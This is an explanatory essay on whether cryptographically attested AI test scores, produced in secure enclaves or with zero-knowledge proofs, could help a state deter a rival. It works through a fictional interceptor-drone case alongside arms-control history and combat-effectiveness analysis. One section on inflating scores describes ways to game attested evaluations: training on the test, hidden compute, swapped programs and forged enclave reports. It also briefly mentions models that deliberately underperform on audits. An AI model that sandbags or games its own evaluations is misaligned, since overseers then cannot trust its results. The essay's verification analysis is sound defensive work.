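# Proven AI test scores, combat effectiveness and deterrence

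## What would a state be trying to prove about its military AI?

Military AI is software that finds targets, steers weapons or advises commanders. A state may want a rival to know how good its military AI is, because a rival that expects its attack to fail is less likely to launch one. But a state can easily exaggerate its claims or rig a demonstration. Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping information secret and authentic, offers firmer evidence by proving that a given program got a certain result on a given test.

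In a fictional case, State A has an interceptor drone, a small aircraft that destroys incoming attack drones by flying into them, and an AI program steers it. Its neighbour, State B, has a large fleet of attack drones and claims one of A's border provinces. The two governments have an agreed test, meaning that both accepted its tasks, scoring and conditions in advance. The test consists of 1,000 simulated engagements that vary the incoming drone's flight path and the weather, and the program succeeds in an engagement if the interceptor reaches the drone in time. A's program succeeds in 950. A sends B this score with an attestation, which is a signed statement, checkable by outsiders, that this program ran on these inputs and gave this result. B never sees the program, but its experts check the signature and find nothing wrong. B's leaders must now decide what, if anything, the score changes.

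### Capability and resolve

Deterrence means dissuading a rival from attacking by making it expect that an attack will fail or bring unacceptable losses. A's interceptors rely on the expectation of failure, which scholars call deterrence by denial: if they stop most of B's drones, B gains little by sending them. A missile aimed at B's capital would rely on the expectation of losses, which is called deterrence by punishment. Both depend on what B believes, so a mediocre interceptor that B overrates may deter it better than an excellent one it has never heard of.

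The rival has to perceive "both the capability and the will" to carry out a threat, according to the Washington think tank Defense Priorities (2025). Scholars usually call the will resolve. A test score is evidence only of capability. B could fully accept the 950 and still expect A's government to give up the province, or to keep its interceptors at home to guard the capital. In January 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described a US defence perimeter in Asia that left out South Korea, and that June North Korea invaded. Historians still argue over how much the speech mattered. But the United States was then the strongest military power in the world, and the North Koreans could not have learned from even a perfect record of its weapons' performance whether Washington would use them in Korea.

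The fictional case is fairly easy for A, because few rivals doubt that a state will shoot down drones over its own territory. They would have more reason to doubt A's resolve if it had promised to protect a distant ally, and a score would do much less to support that promise. The RAND study *Deterring Russia and Iran* (2023), by Martini, Radin and colleagues, combined expert roundtables with statistics and found a similar split among older signals. The experts thought that exercises and short deployments showed capability well but showed commitment less well than troops stationed abroad. In the statistical analysis, naval visits and bomber flights had no significant effect on deterrence, and may even have made rivals more inclined to test limits. The study was finished before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so it omits the largest recent case. Still, an attested score (a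 result on an agreed test that comes with an attestation) puts even less at stake than a bomber flight does, because A risks no soldiers by sending it.

Defense Priorities adds that the rival must also believe it will not suffer if it holds back. B gets no such assurance from the 950. B might even reason that a neighbour safe from drones is freer to start a war.

### Four claims behind one number

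When A's ambassador hands over the result, B's leaders may hear a good deal more than the attestation covers. Four different claims are in play:

1. The score claim: this program succeeded in 950 of 1,000 engagements on the agreed test.
2. The deployment claim: this program is the one that steers A's interceptors in the field.
3. The weapon claim: the interceptors succeed about this often in battle.
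4. The force claim: A's forces would defeat B's attack.

An attestation is very nearly enough to prove the score claim, and the technique already exists. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested a language model inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that hides what it is computing from the machine's owner and can attest to it. The enclave signed a statement that tied the score to hashes of the model, the test program and the test questions. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if the file is altered at all. If A dropped the fifty hardest engagements, B would therefore see that the test's fingerprint had changed. B does have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and it has to have judged the test worth agreeing to in the first place.

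The attestation identifies only the program that ran in the test, so A could still enter a better program than the one its interceptors carry. To rule that out, A would have to produce the same fingerprint from the weapon itself. Schnabl and colleagues designed a civilian version of this check, in which a person who puts a question to the model receives, with the answer, an attestation that it came from the model with the published score. They suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use the method in court after an accident to prove that the audited model was driving. In both examples, somebody with an interest in the result has access to the running system or its records, but B has no such access. The interceptors sit in A's depots, and A would have to fit each one with attesting hardware and let it report to a hostile government, which might reveal how many there are and which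 units hold them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a related proposal for chips that would let other states verify that a new AI-based weapon has a defence-only configuration.

A fingerprint identifies one version of a program. If A updates its software in April, the score it earned in March belongs to a version it no longer flies. A has good reason to update often, because B will keep changing its drones. A therefore needs new evidence for the deployment claim with each version, even though its proof of the earlier score remains valid.

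Evidence for the weapon claim has to come from outside the simulator. It can come from operational tests, in which ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions meant to resemble war, but the best evidence comes from war itself. If the 1,000 engagements in the agreed test are independent draws from one pool, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the program's true success rate is narrow, from about 93.5 to 96.2 per cent. But that interval allows only for luck in which engagements came up, and not for a dirty lens, a tired launch crew, or a decoy that nobody thought to put in the pool.

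Even a state testing its own systems will find it hard to say in advance how much such things matter. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, lists four problems that together undermine testers' ability to generalise from particular tests: small changes in input can change a model's output, outputs are unpredictable in practice, the model depends in complicated ways on its training data, and the configuration of the whole system keeps changing. B, with only one attested number, is in a far worse position to generalise than those teams.

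The force claim is about a contest, so no test of A's program alone could establish it. Suppose that A owns 500 interceptors, each good for one attempt, and that each succeeds 95 per cent of the time in real combat. If B sends 2,000 drones, A stops about 475 and about 1,525 get through. Now suppose instead that A has 4,000 cheaper interceptors that succeed only 70 per cent of the time. It can send two at every drone, and if the two attempts are independent, about 180 get through. A's defence is much better in the second case, despite the lower success rate. To judge the force claim, B needs to know about A's stocks, radars, crews and supply lines, and about B's own forces and plans, some of which A cannot know.

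Both sides could be wrong about that last point. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that because assessments of AI are imprecise, different parties will reach different conclusions about how it affects the balance of power, and two sides might go to war each believing that it stands a good chance of winning. They are writing about the rivalry between the United States and China over systems far more powerful than a drone's guidance program, but the argument also applies here. The 950 would remove one source of disagreement between A and B, which is how the program does on the agreed test. Bargaining theory, the study of why rivals sometimes fight instead of settling, can help answer whether that disagreement matters to B's decision.

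### Why software is harder to show than tanks

States have long checked each other's weapons, but mostly physical ones. Satellites can photograph tank parks and missile silos. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain that silos are easy to verify because they are large, don't move, and look like little else. Biotechnology is hard to verify because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents.

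Inspectors have used instruments to tell weapons apart when looking is not enough. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe the standard example. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, signed in 1987, banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads that gave off different patterns of neutrons, so inspectors could tell them apart with a neutron detector. Fujimoto and Benz point out that trained experts can independently check this kind of physical measurement against an objective standard, but they find nothing comparable for AI. The nearest candidate is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal numbers, and it does not yet yield conclusions that experts generally accept.

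They worry mainly about dangerous behaviour, such as a model that escalates a crisis, and the gap they describe is wider than the one A faces. A wants to show only how its program did on a list of engagements, which an attestation can do. But B would still have no equivalent of the neutron count, because it can't take a reading from the interceptor itself and compare it with a known value for "good". B can count A's airframes and launchers from orbit, but satellite photographs don't show the code inside. B may not even be able to tell whether a human or a computer is in control because, as an article in Lawfare explains, the same weapon could attack under either. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, quoted in the article, called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", while recommending that the government look for ways to change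 that.

Film of a successful interception would not help B much either. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), physical weapons can tangibly demonstrate what they do, but claims about AI are hard to substantiate, partly because AI is software and partly because past claims have hidden how much of the work humans were doing. B could not tell from the film whether a skilled pilot was flying. An attested score is an improvement here because it ties the result to a program.

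A satellite count of tanks never showed how well the crews would fight, and generals have misjudged wars despite having accurate counts. But observers could make the count by their own means. B can photograph A's silos without A's consent, whereas it can have an attested score only if A chooses to run the test and send the result, which A will presumably do when the result is flattering.

That difference in motive also limits what A and B can borrow from arms control. A state under a treaty is tempted to hide weapons, while a state that wants to deter is tempted to exaggerate them. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) lists several ways around the difficulty of verifying software: intrusive inspections, rules about externally visible features such as size, weight and payload, or limits on computing infrastructure. These could help show that a state has stayed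 under a ceiling, but B could not learn from them whether A's interceptor hits its targets.

Even with a better instrument, B's leaders would still have a decision to make. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and each number reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. For AI, Daley concludes that a cryptographic protocol can limit what a proof reveals but cannot settle how much remaining risk a government should accept. In the fictional case, the mathematics can establish that the 950 is genuine, but B's leaders must still judge whether it is a reason to leave the province alone.

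### Where the proofs stand in 2026

The working examples so far are civilian. Schnabl and colleagues tested a small version of Meta's Llama-3.1 language model on rented cloud computers, using 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. The attested version scored 51.4 per cent on the knowledge questions. Nobody has publicly done this for a weapon, and Fujimoto and Benz write that rival states currently lack the shared engineering infrastructure they would need to monitor military AI.

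Diplomacy has not got that far either. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification mechanisms, and classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding. Two months later President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). None of the written statements issued after the talks mentioned the understanding (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither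 side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

As of early December 2026, no state is publicly known to have given a rival an attested score for a military system. A secret exchange is possible but seems unlikely between these two governments, which have not yet said how either would check the much simpler promise to keep a person involved.

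## What does a cryptographic proof of a test score establish?

A proof of the 950 would establish that a particular program succeeded 950 times when a particular piece of test software ran it on a particular set of engagements. How firmly B can believe even this depends on how A produced the proof. A can run the test in a secure enclave, which takes little extra computing but requires B to trust the chip's maker. Or A can construct a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the secret data it used. B then doesn't have to trust a chip, but A needs far more computing power. With either method, A can still get a genuine but misleading score, for example by entering a program too large for its interceptors to carry.

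### An attested test, step by step

Suppose that A and B choose an enclave. They have agreed on the simulator and on what counts as a success, and B will supply the 1,000 engagements. A must not see them beforehand, which makes this a hidden test. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure for a company and an outside evaluator that A and B could follow almost unchanged:

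1. One side starts the enclave on a machine that it owns or rents. As host it can switch the enclave off, but it has no other privilege over the other side.
2. As the software loads, the chip takes a hash of each layer, from the basic firmware up to the simulator. It signs the hashes with a secret key that derives from numbers the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates for its chips, so anybody can check that a signature comes from a genuine one.
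3. A and B each ask the enclave for the signed hashes, and include a new random number in the request so that nobody can answer with an old report. Each side has also built the same software from its source code and hashed the result. If any hash differs from the chip's, that side sends nothing.
4. A encrypts its program and B encrypts its engagements, using a key that the enclave created when it started. Only the enclave can decrypt them, so neither side can read what the other has sent.
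5. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the program through the engagements and counts the successes.
6. The enclave signs a statement containing the count and the hashes of the program, the simulator and the engagements. In the version that Schnabl and colleagues designed, this statement goes into a public log.

B can recompute the hashes of the simulator and the engagements, because it has both, but not the hash of A's program, which it has never seen. B can use that hash only to recognise the same program if it encounters it again. The same arrangement could also run A's program against an attack program supplied by B, though that would be a contest instead of a fixed test.

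B's check of the software in the third step matters most, because the signed hashes show which software ran but not whether that software is sound. The hashes also have to cover everything that affects the result. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post written during a fellowship on AI treaties, Gloria Z (2026) warns that if the measurement leaves out a setting or launch option, a cheat can use it to change the software's behaviour without changing any hash. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a proposal for checks between the United States and China, would therefore have each side commit to the "scaffolding" around a model as well as the model. On A's interceptor, that would include the code that cleans up the camera image and the code that turns the program's output into steering commands.

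A may not want B to read that code. Trask and colleagues suggest letting a side black out parts of its code if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only operations from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers. None of those operations can send data out of the enclave, so B could be confident that A's hidden code isn't sending out the engagements.

### The experiments so far

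The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tried such an enclave with the AI company Anthropic in 2024, using software from the nonprofit OpenMined. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the institute kept its biology questions from Anthropic, Anthropic kept the model from the institute, and the enclave certified that it had run only code both had approved. This was a rehearsal that involved no secrets. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, the questions were also public, and the sample had five rows, according to Trask and colleagues. The test took under two hours once the enclave had the model and the data.

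Schnabl and colleagues' test of Llama-3.1 shows how slow a larger run can be. They used the version with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour). The enclaves, rented from Amazon, couldn't use a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI, so the researchers used ordinary processors and compressed the model, storing each parameter in about 4 bits instead of 16. In the enclave it produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU.

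The researchers put the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but by their own prices, that ratio is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave run cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens against $0.12 on the GPU, about 48 times as much. Most of the penalty comes from running without a GPU. On the same four processor cores, the enclave slowed the model only from 2.04 to 1.84 tokens per second, although the researchers had to rent a larger machine to use it. They expected a version with GPU enclaves to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU inference.

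Trask and colleagues used such a GPU enclave, on an NVIDIA H100, for what they describe as the first test in which one organisation's advanced model and another's questions were both real secrets. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model whose parameters it doesn't publish. The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and belonged to a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Staff of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, encrypted the prompts, decrypted the replies and judged them. In a second test, Singapore's AI safety institute used private prompts of its own.

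The researchers published no scores. They put the computing overhead at under 5 per cent, a figure they took from a 2023 NVIDIA post and did not measure in the pilot. They found that legal agreements and code review held up the work, so computing would not have been the main obstacle even if the real overhead were several times higher.

They also accepted compromises that would matter more between A and B. Some of Google's code used proprietary methods, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it. Outsiders could read the source of the enclave's operating system but couldn't rebuild it exactly, because each build uses private signing keys. Google made the model and ran the computer, and its own service signed and verified the enclave's report. AVERI knew it couldn't inspect all the code and went ahead, which is reasonable between partners. If Google were State A, B would have to take A's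 word for much of what the enclave is meant to prove.

### Whom B has to trust

An enclave protects its users as long as the operator of the machine and the manufacturer of the chip don't collude against them. A hospital that rents a cloud computer can reasonably assume that they won't, since both companies would lose customers. B can't assume this as easily, because if A has its own chip industry, A's government may own the machine and be able to give orders to the manufacturer.

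Collusion could also let A forge a score, as well as see B's engagements. Gloria Z points out that anyone who has a chip's secret key, or can certify a new key, can in principle sign a valid report about any software without having the chip. A could then report 950 for a program it had never run, and B would find nothing wrong with the signature. Researchers have also broken the protections of commercial enclaves many times, and a state that keeps the machine in its own building has far more opportunity to tamper with it than a distant hacker does. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states.

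A rough calculation shows how much this doubt weakens A's report. The strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose A claims that its program can get 950 on the agreed test. If the claim is true, A will send a report of 950. If it is false, A can send one only by forging it, and B thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that A could and would do that. The report is then 20 times more probable if the claim is true. If B initially gave the claim a 20 per cent chance of being true, it should now raise that to about 83 per cent. But if B puts the chance of forgery at 50 per cent, the ratio is only 2, and B should raise its estimate to only about 33 per cent. A longer or better test wouldn't help, because the risk of forgery would stay the same.

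The answer thus depends on who makes the chip. The main suppliers of the enclaves in these experiments (Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and Amazon) are American. If A were the United States or a close ally, a Chinese government in B's position would have good reason to fear forgery. If A were a small state on bad terms with Washington, B might find the same chip convincing, since the manufacturer would not want to help A cheat. But A would then have to trust an unfriendly country's hardware with its interceptor program.

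Using several chips doesn't remove the conflict. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on enclaves from different manufacturers, so that each party can rely on whichever one it trusts, but they acknowledge that a single broken enclave can leak the model or the test. If A added a chip made in B's country, B would have little reason to fear a forged score, but B's engineers would have their best chance of reading the program.

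Physical access can make up for some of what the chips lack. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspecting data centres can often substitute for technical methods. They also discuss data centres that all parties consider secure, though they call this "a tall order". A and B might put the machine in a neutral country, with guards from both sides. A's officials could not then tamper with it, but both states would still depend on the manufacturer. Gloria Z hopes for security chips with published designs in the longer run. Some commercial products, such as Chromebooks, already use them, but outsiders still can't see much of how factories turn a design into a chip.

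### Proof without a trusted chip

With a zero-knowledge proof, A could do the computing on its own machines and B could check the result on B's. A first commits to its program by publishing a short fingerprint of the parameters, so it can't change them later without B noticing. It then writes the program's computation as a very large set of equations and proves that it knows values satisfying all of them.

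Most of the computation in a neural network consists of multiplying numbers and adding up the products, so A mainly has to prove that some very long sums are correct. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a review of such systems, describe the usual method, the sumcheck protocol. Take a sum with only four terms, f(0,0) + f(0,1) + f(1,0) + f(1,1), where f is a polynomial and A claims that the total is v. The exchange goes as follows:

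- A sends B a polynomial g(x) and claims that it equals f(x,0) + f(x,1) for every x.
- B checks that g(0) + g(1) = v. It then picks a random number r and asks A to prove that f(r,0) + f(r,1) = g(r), a sum with two terms instead of four.
- After another round of the same kind, only one value of f is left, and B checks it against the data that A committed to at the start.

If A lied about v, it has to send a false g to pass B's first check. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so when B picks r at random from an enormous range, the false g will almost certainly give the wrong value at r. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. In practice A can derive the random numbers by hashing its own earlier messages, so it can write the whole proof in advance and send it to B as a file. Extra steps hide the parameters from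 B.

B needs little computation, but A needs a lot, partly because the proof has to account for every intermediate value the model computes. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) counts about 600 billion such values for a model with about 32 billion parameters reading 16,384 tokens. Another reason is that AI chips are built for fast, approximate arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on whole numbers.

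The best public figure for a large model comes from FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026. The researchers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion parameters, of which it uses about 17 billion for any one token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and a computer without a GPU can check it in about 17 seconds. Proving speed has improved quickly. Anthropic's technical report, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), says that an earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve processes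 about 110 tokens per second.

Solberg's own system, Sable, takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference it proves, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's parameters, so A couldn't safely use Sable.

For A's test, a 72-fold overhead would be manageable. If each engagement lasts 20 simulated seconds and the program chooses a steering command 30 times per second, the 1,000 engagements require 600,000 runs of the program. At a hundredth of a second each, the runs take 100 minutes on one GPU, and the proof would take about five days. Nobody has published the overhead for software that steers a weapon, and it may well differ, but a state could accept a much higher overhead for a test that it runs a few times a year.

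The restrictions on what A can prove cause more difficulty. The simulator reacts to every steering command, so the proof has to cover the simulator as well as the program. Otherwise B would have to replay the engagements from A's commands, revealing how A's interceptors fly. FlashProve also proves only a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, which doesn't behave exactly like the ordinary version. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number model's first choice at every token. A would have to use the whole-number version in its interceptors, or the score would belong to a slightly different program.

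A hidden test also needs more care with a proof than with an enclave, which can keep the engagements from A permanently. A has to compute the proof itself, so it must see them. The two sides can get round this if A commits to its program before B reveals the engagements, then proves how that program did on them. A couldn't have trained on engagements it hadn't seen, but B would need new ones for the next test. Xia and colleagues' review includes a similar system, zkLLMPoT, which proves that a committed model reaches a claimed result on inputs that an auditor chose. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations on one 512-token input took 131 seconds on one GPU.

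In return for the extra work, B no longer depends on any chip manufacturer. The chance of a false proof passing is tiny, about one in 10^31 in Solberg's analysis of Sable. The remaining risk is a mistake in the software. FlashProve's developers wrote machine-checked proofs that their protocol is sound, but those don't cover the fast checker that most people would use. They also wrote a slower reference checker, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. B's experts could write a third checker from the published specification.

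### Three ways to inflate a score

Civilian safety audits often have to guard against scores that are too low. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform. A developer may also want its model to look harmless because regulators might restrict a dangerous one. A state that wants to deter has a motive to inflate its scores, as do civilian developers with something to sell. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found one leading laboratory tested 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the best.

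A wants a high score, which in one respect makes B's task easier, because a program can deliberately score below its ability but not above it. If A's program succeeds in 950 engagements that it has not seen before, it can fly that kind of engagement. An attested score on a hidden test is therefore better evidence when a state claims that its program is capable than when a developer claims that its program is harmless. A could still mislead B by training on the test, by entering a program that runs on more computing power than the interceptor has, or by entering a program that it does not intend to fly.

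| How A could inflate the score | Does attestation stop it? | Does a hidden test stop it? | Would checks on fielded interceptors stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the test | No | Yes | No |
| Extra computing power | Yes, if the agreed software sets a limit | No | Yes, if inspectors also examine the onboard computer |
| A program built only for the test | No | No | Yes, if A allows them |

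Training on the test can raise a score substantially. Suppose A's program succeeds in only 80 per cent of new engagements but never fails in one it has practised. If it has practised 750 of the test's 1,000 engagements, it will score about 950. The enclave will still sign this result, because the program did run and did succeed. Inspecting the interceptors would not reveal the problem either, since they may carry the same program that A trained this way. The problem is common even where nobody intends to cheat. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 language models.

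A hidden test stops this, but A may then worry that B will choose unrepresentative engagements to make its program look bad. To prevent that, the two sides could agree on a large pool of engagements and each send the enclave a secret random number. The sum of the two numbers would decide which engagements to draw, so neither side could steer the choice. B should also limit the number of attempts, which it can count as long as no run can start without its random number. If A entered 27 equally good programs, each with a true success rate of 93 per cent, and every program got a fresh draw, luck alone would raise the best score to about 946 on average.

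Even if the engagements are hidden, A's program can still learn the simulator's flaws. If the simulated attack drones always turn a little too slowly, for example, the program can learn to exploit that and score higher on every engagement in the pool.

Computing power matters because a test in a data centre can use a processor that is far larger and draws far more power than any a small interceptor could carry. In the Llama experiment, for example, the compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4 per cent on the general knowledge questions, while the 16-bit model on a GPU scored 58.9. Some of that gap may be chance, since two other runs of the compressed model, without enclaves, scored 52.6 and 48.6, but all three scores were well below the GPU's. If A's interceptor carried the compressed model and A reported the 16-bit model's score, the attestation would still be valid.

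A and B can prevent this by having the simulator limit the program to a fixed number of arithmetic operations for each steering command. If the program exceeds the limit, it misses its turn. The limit is then part of the software that both sides hash, so the attestation covers it. B still has to know what computer the interceptor carries to set the right limit. It might learn that from a captured or crashed interceptor, or from inspectors if A admitted them.

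Neither attestation nor a hidden test helps B if A submits a program built only for the test and installs a different one in its interceptors. But A would want the stronger program in its weapons too, unless it had a reason not to use it there. The test program may be too large to run on the interceptor, which a computing limit in the test would catch. It may depend on a quirk of the simulator and perform badly in real flight. Or A may not have finished adapting it to the interceptor.

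Inspectors comparing hashes to detect a swapped program wouldn't need to check every interceptor. If A had put a different program in half of its 500 interceptors and inspectors picked ten at random, the chance of all ten carrying the tested program would be about one in 1,000. If A had swapped only a tenth of them, the inspectors would miss it about a third of the time, but a swap that small would hardly change a battle. The inspectors would have to come back after each update, because updating the program changes its hash.

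Even then, the check has to show which program steers the interceptor, not just which one is on board. Gloria Z notes that an enclave can attest to the software inside it while the same computer runs something else outside it. An interceptor could therefore present the right hash on the ground and fly with a different program. Beers and Toner say future versions of OpenMined's system could include protection against swapping an audited model for an unaudited one. Scher and Thiergart propose running the same code and parameters in an enclave during both evaluation and use. For A, that would mean putting an enclave in every interceptor.

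## What else decides whether a weapon with a good score wins battles?

Suppose A accepts all these checks, and B is satisfied that A's interceptors run the program that scored 950. B still has to judge A's combat effectiveness, meaning how far A's forces would achieve their aims against an enemy who resists.

### One engagement

For A to destroy one attack drone, six steps must succeed in order: a radar detects the drone, a data link carries its position to a launch crew, the crew launches an interceptor in time, the airframe and battery work, the program steers the interceptor to a hit, and the warhead destroys the drone. The table gives each step's chance of success, assuming all earlier steps have succeeded. The numbers are invented to show how the calculation works.

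| Step | Chance of success | Share of drones destroyed if this step never failed |
|---|---|---|
| Radar detects the drone | 0.80 | 34% |
| Data link holds | 0.70 | 39% |
| Crew launches in time | 0.75 | 36% |
| Airframe and battery work | 0.85 | 32% |
| AI guides the interceptor to a hit | 0.95 | 29% |
| Warhead destroys the drone | 0.80 | 34% |

Multiplying the six chances gives 0.27, so A destroys about 27 per cent of the drones that B sends. A perfect guidance program would raise that only to about 29 per cent, because the program already rarely fails. If A bought better radios that raised the data link's chance of working from 0.70 to 0.90, it would destroy about 35 per cent.

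B still learns something from the score. If the program hit only 60 per cent of the time, A would destroy about 17 per cent of the drones, so the attested result rules out one way A's defence could be much worse than it looks. But B has no such evidence for the other five steps. If B knows only that the data link works somewhere between 50 and 90 per cent of the time, A could destroy anywhere from 19 to 35 per cent of the drones. Running the agreed test on another 100,000 engagements would not narrow that range.

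The multiplication is valid as long as each figure assumes success at the earlier steps. In practice A would probably measure the steps in separate trials, and then the product can mislead, because one cause can make several steps more likely to fail at once. Suppose that half of B's attacks come in clear weather, when the radar detects 95 per cent of drones and the link works 90 per cent of the time. The other half come in bad weather, when the radar detects 65 per cent and the link works 50 per cent of the time. The averages are still 0.80 and 0.70, and A's overall share barely changes, at 29 per cent. But A destroys 41 per cent of the drones in clear weather and only 16 per cent in bad weather, and B can choose to attack in bad weather. If A knew nothing about how the failures overlap, the six averages would be consistent with any share from zero to 70 per cent.

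Overlap also limits what A can gain by sending two interceptors at each drone. In the table, A's crews launch against only 840 of the 2,000 drones. Once launched, a single interceptor succeeds about 65 per cent of the time, and a pair about 87 per cent. With pairs, A would destroy about 735 drones and 1,265 would get through, most of them because nobody launched at them.

### From one engagement to a campaign

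A campaign is a long series of such engagements, and each one affects the next. Suppose B sends 200 drones every night, and A's crews launch 84 interceptors and destroy about 54 drones. If A starts with 500 interceptors and its factory delivers 20 a day, A runs out on the eighth night. After that it can launch only the day's 20, which destroy about 13 drones, so the share of B's drones it destroys falls from 27 per cent to about 6. With a perfect guidance program, A would destroy 57 drones a night instead of 54 and still run out on the eighth night. Real wars can use up drones even faster. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gives an estimate of 10,000 a day for the war in Ukraine.

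The other steps get worse as the fighting goes on, but the program's score stays the same. If B's attacks reduce detection from 0.80 to 0.60, A's share falls to about 20 per cent until repair crews get the radars working again. If exhausted or frightened launch crews act in time in only half of cases, it falls to about 18 per cent, and with both problems at once to about 14. A's commanders also have to decide how many interceptors to hold back for a larger raid and which towns to leave uncovered.

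What the surviving drones hit matters even more. Of the 200 that B sends in a night, 146 get through. If A parks its vehicles in rows and half of those drones each destroy one, A loses 73 vehicles. If A's units spread out, hide under netting and move often, so that only one drone in ten finds a target, A loses about 15. A perfect guidance program would cut the number of drones that get through from 146 to 143.

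### What armies do with their weapons

Scholars have long tried to explain why some armies get so much more than others out of similar equipment. Millett, Murray and Watman (1987), in *The Effectiveness of Military Organizations*, a study for the Pentagon, define military effectiveness as how well armed forces turn their resources into fighting power. They assess it at four levels:

- Political: whether the armed forces can get money, recruits and industrial support from their own government and society.
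- Strategic: whether their plans serve the nation's goals, at a sensible risk and with the forces they have.
- Operational: how they prepare and run campaigns, including their doctrine, the agreed methods by which an army fights.
- Tactical: how units fight particular engagements.

Improving a force at one level can harm it at another. American troops in Vietnam might have fought better tactically if they had closed with the enemy more often instead of relying on artillery and aircraft, but the extra casualties would probably have reduced political support for the army. Millett and colleagues therefore warn against judging a whole force by adding up estimates for hundreds of small units. The agreed test covers even less than a small unit's performance, because it measures only one step of one engagement.

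Their account of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war shows how much a weapon can depend on the forces around it. After Israel won the 1967 war, its planners relied almost entirely on tanks and aircraft and neglected artillery and infantry. In the first week of the 1973 war, this left Israeli forces exposed to weapons that artillery and infantry could have dealt with. Once the Israelis were using the different arms together again, their ground forces broke through Egypt's air defences, and their aircraft could fight at full strength again. The aircraft themselves had not changed, so a test would have given them the same score throughout the war.

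Millett and colleagues distinguish effectiveness from victory. They judge that Finland's army fought more effectively than the Soviet Union's in the winter of 1939–40, although Finland lost the war and had to give up territory. This distinction suits historians comparing armies, but B cares less about how efficiently A fights than about whether A can take the province and how much it would lose doing so. The political scientist Stephen Biddle's definition is closer to B's concern. In *Military Power* (Biddle 2006, first published in 2004), an attacker is capable if it can destroy a large defending force and take a lot of ground, quickly and with few losses. A capable defender preserves its force, holds its ground, slows the attack and inflicts heavy losses.

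Earlier writers had mostly explained such results by numbers or technology, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016). Biddle puts more weight on force employment, the tactics and doctrine by which an army uses its people and weapons. By 1914, firepower had become so deadly that troops who crossed open ground in large groups were very likely to die, and later weapons have only extended the distance at which this is true. Armies survive by reducing their exposure. They use cover and concealment, spread out, fire to keep the enemy's heads down while they move, and let small units act on their own. They also defend in depth and keep reserves. Biddle calls these practices the modern system. Each generation of weapons does more damage than the last to armies that haven't mastered it, while those that have suffer much less.

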